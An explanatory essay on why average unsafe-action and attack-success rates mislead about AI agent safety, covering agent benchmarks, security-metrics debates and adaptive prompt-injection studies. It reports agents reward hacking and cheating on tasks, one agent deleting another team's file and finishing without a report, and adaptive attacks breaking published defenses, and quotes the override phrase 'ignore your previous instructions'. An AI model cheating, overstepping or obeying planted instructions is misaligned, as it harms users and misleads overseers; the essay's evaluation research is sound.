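# Why average unsafe-action rates may mislead about the safety of autonomous agents

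## What an unsafe-action rate counts

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser, a command line or e-mail to act over several steps with little supervision. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can delete a file or pay an invoice itself. Safety testers therefore look at what the agent did as well as what it wrote. They decide in advance which outcomes to forbid, let the agent work, and check whether it caused any of them. They usually summarize the results as an unsafe-action rate, which is the share of test runs that contain an unsafe action.

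A single percentage lets a buyer easily rank twenty models. Whether that ranking matches the risk of using them depends on details of the test that the percentage does not show.

Some unsafe actions are accidents, such as when an agent misreads a vague request or takes a shortcut that destroys someone's work. Others result from deliberate attacks. A common one is prompt injection, in which someone tries to make an agent act against its user by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's e-mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The agent receives both the request and the message as text, and it may comply with either.

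To say anything definite about attacks, testers need a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, can do, can spend and wants. In *AgentCanary*, a security test for agents, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out a separate scenario for each of five routes by which trouble can reach an agent. The attacker may be the user, or an outsider who can only plant text where the agent will read it. A plug-in may be compromised before the agent loads it, or the agent's stored memory may already hold false facts. The fifth route, "intrinsic failures", needs no attacker. Crossing the five routes with seven kinds of harm gives 35 combinations, which Li and colleagues use as a plan for writing tasks. They explicitly do not claim that all 35 are equally common or feasible.

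### How testers produce a score

Testers write scenarios, each with a task, tools and a forbidden outcome. They run the agent several times on each scenario because its behavior can vary between runs. A program or another AI model then judges every run, and the testers average the verdicts. If every run contains an attack, the average is an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts.

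*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 35 tasks, ran each task five times, and used two kinds of check. Code inspects the simulated system after the run to see, for example, whether the agent issued a refund without verifying the customer's identity. An AI judge reads the conversation, because an agent can refuse the refund and still reveal the customer's passport number. A run counts as safe only if it passes every check.

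In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 everyday chores, mostly without an attacker. The agent gets a short request and a workspace of messy files, and has to do something like pick a restaurant that is open or sort out a freight bill. The team ran 19 models, all but one in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes action). With three effort settings and three attempts at each, that came to 84,600 attempts. An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the tasks against lists of yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the 19 models under test.

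In 17.1% of attempts the agent failed at least one safety criterion. Koc and colleagues also looked at the attempts that a busy user would probably have accepted. Of the 40,871 that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 failed on safety, or 11.2%. (The November 2026 version of the study covered 12 models and found 2,589 such failures among 26,151 correct attempts, or 9.9%.)

Which model appears safer can depend on whether the rate is calculated over all attempts or only correct ones. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of all its attempts, compared with 16.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Among correct attempts, the rates were 7.9% for Luna and 14.2% for Opus. Luna passes fewer than one in five attempts, presumably on the easier tasks, so its lower rate among correct attempts may be due more to which attempts are counted than to safer behavior.

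"Unsafe" also covers omissions. In the tasks that the team set aside for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required them to keep a child's school pickup covered. They failed it in 646 of 846 attempts, and not mentioning the pickup was enough to fail. By the team's own reading, an agent can fail five of the ten most-failed criteria in that group by omission. The pickup criterion is defensible, since forgetting a child at school is a real harm, but a reader who pictures an agent doing something dangerous will misread the number.

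An agent that submits no work can fail every criterion on its task, including safety. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed on safety in 10.3% of attempts in a harness called Pi and in 26.0% in Claude Code. In Claude Code, however, 18.9% of its attempts failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues take as a sign of no finished work to grade.

The judge also adds errors of its own. Human annotators checked a sample of its verdicts on safety criteria and agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. Seventeen fail verdicts are too few to use for correcting the rate.

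The other current example concerns reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding results. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that a carelessly designed training task can lead a model to an unintended solution that still earns a high reward. Efroni warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, and instead plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can catch an agent that uses one.

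The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking table scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of software components. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This was an accident in the sense above because no attack was involved.

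The scores run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be noise. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happened. An average of 4% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats one time in 25 in every scenario, or from one that cheats every time in a single scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembles that single scenario would want to know which kind of agent it has.

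Published cheating rates also use different denominators. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compares three rates for cybersecurity tasks: 0.3% of logs in one audit, 3.4% of successful runs in another, and 37.1% of successful runs in a study of 22 models by the security firm Dreadnode. Differences in the models and in how cheating was detected probably explain much of the spread, but the denominator also matters. The models in Dreadnode's study succeeded in 41.5% of their runs, so cheating in 37.1% of successful runs amounts to 15.4% of all runs.

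### What the score leaves out of expected harm

Someone deciding whether to use an agent wants to know how much harm to expect from it. Let $q(x)$ be how often situation $x$ arises in use, $p(x)$ the chance that the agent takes an unsafe action there, and $L(x)$ the average loss if it does. The expected harm per task is then

$$H = \sum_x q(x)\,p(x)\,L(x).$$

(This is still a mean, and someone who fears one ruinous loss more than many small ones will want a tail measure, a statistic of the most harmful outcomes only.)

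The usual score is a different sum:

$$R = \sum_{x \in T} w(x)\,\hat{p}(x).$$

Here $T$ is the set of test scenarios, $w(x)$ is the weight that the test's designer gives to each, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the share of runs in that scenario that the judge marked unsafe. The designer's weights replace $q$, the loss is 1 for every unsafe action, and the chance of an unsafe action is known only for the situations and attacks that the testers included.

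Two agents can have the same unsafe-action rate but different expected losses. In an invented example, 99% of each agent's tasks are ordinary mail, where a mistake costs \$10, and 1% are payments, where a mistake costs \$5,000. Agent A makes mistakes in 1% of mail tasks and 5% of payments, and Agent B's rates are the reverse. A test that weights one mail scenario and one payment scenario equally gives both agents a rate of 3%. With the 99-to-1 mix of tasks, the expected loss is about \$2.60 per task for A and \$1.00 for B.

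In the tracker's reward-hacking table, the weight $w$ is 1/25 for every scenario. Koc and colleagues started from 10,456,576 requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share, grouped them by similarity, and took the 250 largest groups. An AI model judged 233 of these coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each, from which developers built tasks. This ties the test to real use far better than an invented list of tasks would. Yet each of the final 100 tasks has a weight of 1/100, however common the requests behind it, and reviewers also selected tasks for difficulty. Vincent Koc told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that the team wanted tasks "that gave us good signals on how the models were performing". That is a sensible aim for comparing models, but a chore that every agent handles safely doesn't help to compare them, even though it may make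 up much of a day's work.

The weights matter most when an agent's behaviour varies a lot between situations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 where they could see their neighbours' work. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. If those two rates stayed fixed, a test in which a tenth of the agents had a cheating neighbour would give an overall rate of 6.2%, and one in which half did would give 23%, even though the models were the same. For attacks, $q$ probably has no fixed value, because an adaptive attacker, who studies the system and changes the attack in response, will seek out situations where $p$ is high.

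An unsafe-action rate does not measure how much harm each failure causes, and Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their study "does not include a principled way to measure harm". On the freight task, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 340 of 846 attempts. On a travel task, 74 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that required agents to name the right contact, Meera Shah, and keep a client's details from a different Meera. Either failure makes an attempt unsafe, and an attempt with both a trivial and a costly failure still counts once.

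User reports suggest that real losses vary widely. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which an AI classifier graded by harm. It rated 40.7% negligible, 38.1% minor, meaning that the user could recover the loss, 17.1% significant, and 3.4% severe, meaning that the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people are more likely to post about a wiped disk than a misnamed file, so these shares are a poor guide to how often each grade occurs. Still, the range of reported harm makes it hard to defend setting every loss to 1.

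A test can estimate the chance of an unsafe action, $\hat{p}$, only for the scenarios it includes, and modest changes to a scenario can change the estimate greatly. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran the same 14 models on the same tasks under two regimes. Attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time when the agent worked alone, and 41.1% of the time when a simulated user took part in the conversation and could influence the outcome. On the tasks about phishing-style marketing campaigns, the rate rose from 2.2% to 61.5%, so testing only the solitary agent would have made those tasks look nearly safe. Several things change at once between the two regimes, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

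Wording alone can have a similar effect. Kouremetis reports that in Dreadnode's study, stricter instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra was told that the test would measure its own ability at chess and used a chess program in 20 of 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used a chess program in none of five games. Five games is a tiny sample, and it is debatable whether the original behaviour was cheating, which is largely Hoang's point.

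A low rate of one kind of unsafe action also does not imply a low rate of another. The newest Gemini models are well behind the leaders on Gray Swan's reward-hacking table, but Faisal notes that they were among the strongest on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test.

An unsafe-action rate therefore describes a system (a model, its harness and its instructions) together with a test distribution, meaning the test scenarios and their weights. Each of the three replacements can fail separately, and correcting one of them may make the comparison worse. Suppose the testers of agents A and B learn the true mix of work and weight mail at 99%. A's score falls to about 1.0% and B's rises to about 5.0%, so A looks almost five times as safe, although its expected loss is 2.6 times B's. If the testers then include the losses, they conclude that B is the better choice, which is correct for the scenarios they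 have. But suppose those scenarios leave out forged invoices, which come with one payment request in ten. If B pays forged invoices half the time and A does no worse with them than with genuine ones, B's expected loss is about \$3.45 per task, compared with \$2.60 for A.

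## What security researchers have objected to in security metrics

Computer-security researchers were arguing over security metrics long before anyone tested an AI agent. Managers wanted to know how secure a system was and whether a new defense had helped. Researchers offered them many metrics, but other researchers doubted that these measured security at all. Their objections are relevant here because an attack success rate is a security metric. Not all of the objections apply fully, though, because an agent may respond differently each time to the same input, and a tester can run it again for little money.

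The dispute over security metrics is part of a longer one over whether security research is, or could be, a science. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) quote complaints about the field's weak foundations from as early as 1987. In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) trace the official push for a "science of security" to the US Department of Defense in about 2008. The department worried that it had no tools to "reliably predict or even measure cyber-security", and asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether science could help. JASON wrote in its 2010 report that it is "not possible to definitively measure a level of security."

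Research groups called lablets, at Carnegie Mellon and other universities, still set out to build what *Science of Security Hard Problems A Lablet Perspective* describes as foundations for the field. Among the funders, the US National Security Agency hoped for laws, axioms and provable theories, while a British institute founded in 2012 wanted evidence, as in medicine, of how much risk each measure removes and what it costs. By 2017, Herley and van Oorschot had concluded that the field kept ignoring lessons other sciences had settled, while Spring and colleagues had looked at much the same record and found a working science with some bad philosophy attached.

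### Holes turn up where people look

The number of security holes found in a program depends on how many people look for them, how skilled they are and what they stand to gain, none of which is a property of the program. If holes appeared at random and at a steady rate, then after five years of ten reports a year we could expect about ten more next year. But if a criminal gang takes an interest in the program, the count may rise to fifty without any change to the code. Likewise, a program may have no known holes only because nobody has tried to attack it.

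Flater, in slides for a NIST workshop on software metrics, argues that prediction is the hard part and that a count of known vulnerabilities is a poor substitute for it. Attackers also change what there is to count by inventing new strategies and new classes of attack. *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods* (Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes, 2015) lists this among the reasons why security is harder to measure than most things.

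The best reply is that attackers have limited resources, and Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that adapting usually uses some of them. An attacker who has perfect knowledge and can switch methods effortlessly is hard to model, but probabilities are useful for modeling an attacker with realistic limits. Someone who can easily guess passwords has little reason to stand behind people and watch them type. Past rates therefore carry some information about future ones, as long as the resources needed for an attack and its rewards stay roughly the same.

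The objection matters little for an agent's accidents, because nobody is searching for the vague request that makes the agent delete the wrong folder. Users make such requests by chance during their work, so last month's accident rate is a fair guide to next month's if the agent and the work stay the same. An attack success rate, however, depends partly on the testers. Ten attacks that someone wrote in an afternoon may give a very different rate from ten that someone found in a month of searching, even against the same agent.

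Cheap reruns solve only part of this. If an attack works 2% of the time and a tester runs it 1,000 times, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.0044,$$

or less than half a percentage point. The tester now knows a lot about that attack and nothing new about the one that nobody wrote. What cheap runs do allow is for the tester to vary the effort deliberately, for example by letting an automated search for attacks run for an hour and then for a day, and recording how far the success rate climbs.

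### An assumption can be a way in

*Final Report 2008 Berkeley SoS Workshop* (2008), from a workshop on the science of security sponsored by US government agencies, raises an objection that applies to almost any metric. Reducing a complicated system to one number requires assumptions, such as which inputs an attacker controls. Attackers may violate those assumptions, so "any assumptions embedded in a metric are potential security vulnerabilities". The report suggests that the field needs a "meta-metric" for the risk these assumptions carry.

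A wrong assumption about an attacker will usually make a system look safer than it is, because attackers look for the places where the assumption fails. The error is more predictable in direction than in a weather forecast, where a wrong assumption may make the result too high or too low.

Almost the same objection applies to agents. Aleksandrov and colleagues' phishing-style marketing tasks looked nearly safe when the agent worked alone, but relying on that result would have meant assuming that an attacker could not influence the agent through conversation.

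Testers of agents can check assumptions with little effort by moving the planted instruction from the body of an e-mail to an attachment, translating it, or lengthening the conversation, and then rerunning the tests. The spread of the resulting rates is a crude version of the meta-metric, but it covers only the assumptions the testers thought to vary.

A common reply is to measure changes in security instead of absolute security. Even if nobody can say how secure a system is, a test might show that a defense made it more secure, because a faulty assumption would distort the measurements before and after in much the same way. This comparison is easy to set up with agents, since the tester can keep the model, tasks and attacks fixed while switching a filter on and off. Sanders, in a keynote on measuring security, asks whether anyone can show that such measures hold up across a wide variety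 of situations.

Suppose a filter lowers an agent's attack success rate from 20% to 2% by catching stock phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions". Against an attacker who rewords the instruction, the rate may be 20% with or without the filter. The 18-point drop was real, but only for the attacks tested. Relative metrics don't require the testers' attacks to be as strong as real ones, but they still require the defense to help about as much against attacks the testers left out.

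### One flaw can undo the other defenses

Software tends to be more brittle than a bridge. One weak bolt usually makes a bridge only slightly weaker, and engineers can state its load limit. Any part of a software system may contain a flaw, including the parts whose job is security, and a single flaw can remove all the protection that a part provides. In a simple case that Herley and van Oorschot discuss, a 128-bit encryption key is far harder to guess than a 64-bit one but no better against someone who can steal the key. Someone who carefully measures the strong part may therefore learn little about the security of the whole system.

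Adding more layers of defense helps less than one would hope. If three layers each stop 99 out of 100 attempts and fail independently, an attacker who has to get past all three at once will need about a million attempts on average. But an attacker with a copy of the system can work on one layer at a time and keep whatever succeeds. That takes about 100 attempts per layer, and because these add instead of multiplying, the total is only about 300.

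Engineers might be able to design layers of defense whose difficulties multiply, perhaps by having each layer repair itself so that the attacker must keep starting over. Few people would claim that ordinary software is built this way, but if it were, it could be meaningfully rated by attacker effort, as safes are.

Agents are less brittle than ordinary software in that a planted instruction that worked once may fail on the next run, whereas a programming flaw, once found, can usually be exploited every time. An agent's weakness is therefore a matter of degree, which a rate naturally expresses. Reruns also let testers attack all of an agent's defenses together and measure how often the attack succeeds. Multiplying the rates for each layer instead would assume that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful if one layer is a filter that is itself an AI model, since the same wording can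 fool both the filter and the agent.

Averaging over attacks hides which ones work, just as averaging over scenarios hides where an agent cheats. A 2% average success rate over fifty attacks may mean that one attack works every time and the other forty-nine never do.

### Researchers rarely check metrics against outcomes

One way to validate a security metric is to check whether systems with better scores later suffer less harm. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed work on security metrics and models from 1981 to 2008 and found that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear".

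Miani and colleagues report that the survey covered 90 works and that only a minority used empirical validation. Most of those showed how to apply a method but did not test whether its output represented security. Only the work on modeling vulnerabilities had convincing empirical results. Most of the methods also relied on assumptions that had no empirical basis or did not suit the system. Some assumed that events were independent, and some assumed that a system stayed the same over time, which fits the wear of machine parts better than it fits attacks.

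Miani and colleagues describe two other surveys with similar findings. In one from 2004, only one of 57 metrics had any empirical validation. A later survey of 43 works found no empirical evidence linking the metrics to what they were meant to measure. A NIST report on security metrics also notes that little had been reported on metrics that proved useful in practice. A metric can therefore be popular for decades without anyone learning whether it works, though this doesn't show that security is impossible to quantify.

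In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, Shostack argues that Verendel used the wrong standard. "Security" is too broad to represent correctly with numbers, but so is "health", and doctors still measure many aspects of health usefully. Miani and colleagues later found some support for this when they classified 57 papers. Most of the papers tried to measure something broad, such as the security of a whole network or organization, but attempts at validation were more common among those with a narrow target.

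An unsafe-action rate has the advantage of measuring something fairly narrow. It also partly avoids the independence problem, since a tester can start every run from the same clean state. But rerunning a test shows only whether the score is repeatable. Testing whether the score predicts harm would require following several agents doing comparable work, counting both tasks and losses, and checking whether agents with lower scores had smaller losses. Collections of user complaints can't settle this because they don't include the number of tasks that went well.

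The assumption that failures are independent is also harder to defend once an agent is in use. If ten thousand companies run the same model, an instruction that hijacks one company's agent will probably work on many of the others. A rate of 1% might mean small, steady losses, or long periods with almost none followed by many in a single week.

### No observation shows that a system is secure

Herley's objection is about logic and would apply even if data were plentiful. Calling a system secure means claiming that certain bad outcomes will not happen. A successful attack proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because even after a year without incidents, the bad outcome may still happen.

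Refuting a claim of the form "X is necessary for security" would require observing a secure system that lacks X, which nobody can ever do. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure. New attacks can justify adding a defensive measure, but no evidence can justify removing one, so measures pile up and nobody can rank them.

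The weaker claim that a measure X "improves security" is also hard to refute. If people with and without X fare equally well, its defenders can explain the result in three ways. X may be a backup, like a lifeboat, that matters only when something else fails. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to have detected a benefit. Herley estimates that for an attack that hits one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of users for several years.

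Herley also suggests that anyone who claims a security measure is necessary should state in advance the conditions under which it should make a visible difference to outcomes. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. Claims that a measure is sufficient don't need this step, because one successful attack refutes them.

An unsafe-action rate already has the form that Herley recommends if it is stated properly. The claim "this agent takes an unsafe action in at most 2% of runs on these attacks" includes its conditions, and 40 failures in 1,000 runs would be very strong evidence against it. The objection applies when somebody shortens the claim to "this agent is safe". Even a perfect score does not justify the shorter claim. If the true rate on a set of attacks were 1%, a tester would still see no failures in 300 runs about 5% of the time, and would still not have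 tried other attacks.

Tests on agents are easy to rerun, so a tester can stage attacks that a company would otherwise have to wait for, and can repeat a rare attack a thousand times. Testers can also check whether a rarely needed safeguard is a useful backup. For example, to test a confirmation step before payments, a tester can switch off the filter in front of it and count how many fraudulent payments the step catches. If it catches none, that is some evidence for removing it. However, the step may look useless only because none of the test attacks took the path that it blocks.

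### Proofs and observations support different claims

Herley and van Oorschot argue that security researchers repeatedly mix deduction with observation, most visibly in the phrase "provable security". A deduction is certain given its premises, but a general rule drawn from observations may always turn out to be wrong. A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and we have to observe the real system to learn whether it fits that description. Combining a rigorous proof with a less rigorous observation cannot produce a rigorous guarantee.

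One of their examples is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers broke a version of it that had a security proof. The proof was sound, but its model left out the different ways real programs report errors. Attackers could send small pieces of encrypted data, watch how the receiving computer reacted, and gradually recover information.

Cryptographers have heatedly defended their proofs. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called a similar attack by Koblitz and Menezes "utterly wrong". Herley and van Oorschot themselves concede what is probably a better defense, which is that a proof narrows doubt to a short list of assumptions, so people know where to look when something breaks. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, observes that attackers still find flaws in spite of provable security, and tries to explain what prevents reliable statements about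 the security of software.

An unsafe-action rate comes from observation, but using it to judge safety still involves deductions about the software around the model. For example, someone might read in a description of the harness that the agent has no e-mail tool and conclude that it cannot leak data by e-mail. That conclusion is wrong if the agent can also send mail from a command line, which only an inspection of the installed system will reveal.

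Confidence intervals raise the same issue less obviously. Gray Swan's interval for Claude Opus 5.5 can be read as a range for the agent's cheating rate at a particular company only if the tested situations resemble a random sample of that company's work, which the statistics cannot establish. Extra runs of the same 25 scenarios would probably narrow the interval without making that assumption any more certain. The narrower interval may mislead readers more because it looks more exact.

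### Do the objections ask too much?

Spring and colleagues think that much of this debate relies on an outdated picture of science. They list five common complaints: that security researchers cannot run proper experiments, cannot reproduce results, have no laws of nature, share no common language, and are only doing engineering. They trace these complaints to logical empiricism, a school of philosophy from the first half of the twentieth century, in which science tests general statements against observation. Later philosophers largely modified or abandoned that picture. Paleontologists cannot rerun an extinction and biologists have few universal laws, but both are still considered scientists.

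Herley and van Oorschot want researchers to try to refute claims because, they argue, evidence can definitively refute a claim but never prove one. Spring and colleagues reply that this is true only of claims with a strict logical form, which useful claims in biology and sociology seldom have. Researchers in those fields look for mechanisms, meaning the parts and interactions that produce an effect, and collect several kinds of evidence about them.

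This reply works best against demands for certainty. A claim that an agent fails in 4% of runs can be useful without being a law of nature, and one surprising run does not refute it. But the reply barely addresses the points about attackers' effort, hidden assumptions and brittle software, which concern what is being measured and would hold under any philosophy of science. Spring and colleagues concede that conclusions in security research are often fragile or dependent on context, and that fragility is the main worry for someone choosing an agent.

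Their advice about mechanisms is still useful to testers. Requests and planted instructions both reach the agent as text, so a tester who understands this has reason to expect that moving an instruction from an e-mail to a calendar entry will not make the agent safe, and can choose variations that test the cause. Herley and van Oorschot also make the useful observation that breaking a system is much more informative if people believed it was secure than if they already believed it was insecure. Few people now believe that agents are immune to planted instructions, so one more successful attack adds little information, and it makes sense to ask how often attacks succeed and under what conditions.

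Agents differ most from older systems in how their results can be reproduced. Spring and colleagues borrow a list of five ways to do this: repeat a test with the original materials, replicate it with rebuilt ones, vary one element on purpose, reproduce its general idea in a similar setting, or corroborate its result by other means. Repeating a test on an agent is easy, at least until the developer withdraws that version of the model, and varying it takes only a little more work. Corroborating a result is much harder. For example, the three cheating rates that Kouremetis compares come from studies so different that none confirms or contradicts the others.

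## How adaptive attackers separate the average from the risk

A benchmark averages over all the attacks in its collection, but an attacker who learns that one works and ninety-nine fail will use only the one that works. An agent with a good average can therefore be much easier to hijack than one with a worse average.

Imagine that testers run the same 100 attacks against two agents (not the pair from the payments example). Agent A fails 2% of the time against each attack. Agent B fails 80% of the time against one attack and never against the other 99. If $p_i$ is an agent's failure rate against attack $i$, the benchmark reports the mean, while an attacker who knows the best attack gets the maximum:

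$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i, \qquad p_{\max} = \max_i\, p_i.$$

Agent A's mean and maximum unsafe-action rates are both 2%. Agent B's mean is 0.8%, but its maximum is 80%. B therefore has the better average, but it acts unsafely 40 times as often as A against an attacker who knows its weak point.

The mean is still the right number for some attackers. Someone who picks one of the 100 attacks at random will succeed against B only 0.8% of the time, and for that person B really is the harder target. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that come from people who know the weak point, and assume that everyone else picks at random. B's failure rate is then

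$$0.8\,s + 0.008\,(1-s),$$

which exceeds A's 2% once $s$ is above about 1.5%. One informed attempt in 65 is enough to make B the worse choice.

Attackers can also find B's weak point fairly easily. Anyone who tries all 100 attacks once has an 80% chance of exposing it, and can then reuse the attack or share it. The same search against A has an 87% chance of producing a success, but the attacker would gain little from it, because the attack that worked would still work only 2% of the time.

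Real agents presumably fall somewhere between A and B. To find out where, researchers have to let the attacker adapt.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Developers often test defenses on a static test set, meaning attacks chosen before anyone has seen the system under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

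The defenses included extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, and separate filter models. Some protect chatbots from users who want forbidden content, which is a different problem from protecting an agent's user. The results most relevant to agents come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to do office and travel tasks. On 80 AgentDojo test cases, Nasr and colleagues compared the benchmark's standard static attack with an automated search that generated an attack and revised it based on what the agent did.

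Of the 32 combinations of model and defense tested, counting "no added defense" as a defense, 12 had a 0% attack success rate against the static attack. Against the search, the same 12 had rates between 47% and 89%. The rate for GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, for example, rose from 0% to 75%.

A static score of zero did indicate a somewhat harder target. The 12 combinations that scored zero averaged 69% under the search, and the other 20 averaged 93%. But as an estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve, zero was too low by at least 47 percentage points.

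How much this matters depends on the resources and access the attackers had. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. Their threat models range from an attacker who sees only the system's output to one with full access to the model's internals. For some defenses, they trained an attacking model while it attacked, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case, and let it read the published description of the defense.

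The AgentDojo search took much less effort. It was limited to 800 queries per test case, and where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the combination. It had some help that an outsider might lack, such as a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Knowing how the defense worked also helped, though less than one might expect. Against the MELON defense, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

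Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked agents for \$20,000 in prizes. Participants didn't know which defenses were in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live. The average success rate of their submissions was often low. With one defense, it was between 0.2% and 12%, depending on the model. Yet at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

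An average over submissions mostly reflects who took part and how often they tried. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of submissions without a filter and 23.8% with one. The filter seems unlikely to have made the agent so much weaker. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting, and that alone could raise the success rate.

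These results cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses in which the agent settles its plan before reading any outside material, because their attacks could not have succeeded against such defenses in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, but they are a reason not to conclude that every defense will fail. The researchers think that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A company that expects only copied attacks may reasonably care about the static rate.

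### What an attacker learns between attempts

Adaptive attackers get more attempts than a static test set allows, and they learn from the ones that fail. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated these two advantages in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a defending model does a job such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, while an attacking model controls part of what the defending model reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the response to each attempt. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds.

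Three models played both attacker and defender in every pairing, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows, for each defending model, the share of contests the attacker had won by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
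| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gives an earlier and slightly higher range for round 15, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Scoring only the first round would have made all three models look almost immune. The researchers stopped at round 15 to save computing power, but the pooled rate was still rising, so the last row isn't an upper limit.

More attempts alone would raise the rates somewhat. To measure the effect of learning, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the scenarios with an attacker that had the same 15 attempts but could not see its earlier ones or the responses to them. It won none of 36 contests, whereas the attacker with a memory won 13 of 36. The samples are small and two of the 13 wins are debatable, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who runs many unrelated attacks may therefore overlook much of what an attacker can find by following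 up on a near miss.

The measured rate for the same defending model also depended on which model attacked it. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 2.9% of contests when the attacker was GPT-5.4 and in 14.3% when it was another copy of Opus. Using all three attackers uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best single attacker, but took three times as many contests.

Opus's failures were concentrated, much like agent B's. It lost 25 of its 315 contests (7.9%). It never lost in 14 of the 21 scenarios, and 17 of its losses came from two scenarios. In one of those two, a coding assistant has to keep a previous user's password secret. Opus failed in 9 of 15 contests there, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed once. When Jain and colleagues reran the scenario with 60 contests per model, Opus failed 30 times, GPT-5.4 6 times and Gemini 3 times.

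Gemini was weak in a different scenario, about accepting a conference paper, where it failed 26 out of 60 times and Opus never failed. The average failure rates of Opus and GPT-5.4 were statistically indistinguishable. Someone choosing a coding assistant by those averages would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5.4, even though it was much better at keeping the password.

An attacker can't exploit this kind of concentration as freely as in the A and B example. Agent B was weak against a particular attack, which anyone who can reach the agent may use. A weakness in one scenario matters only if the agent does that kind of work, and an outsider can't switch an agent from code review to customer service. But the outsider can look for a company whose agent does the vulnerable job.

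In another control experiment, giving the defending model a memory of earlier rounds cut the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. The main figures therefore apply to an attacker who can start a new session for each attempt, and probably overstate the danger from one who can't. The defending models also had no tools, so a failure meant producing a forbidden output, not taking an action with consequences. All three models now have successors.

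### One permission check, many rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a good example of how widely the rates for one system can vary. It used to ask the user for permission before taking most risky actions. In a newer setting called auto mode, another AI model (the classifier) reads the user's requests and the agent's proposed action and decides whether to allow it. A separate probe scans what the agent reads and warns the agent if the material appears to contain planted instructions.

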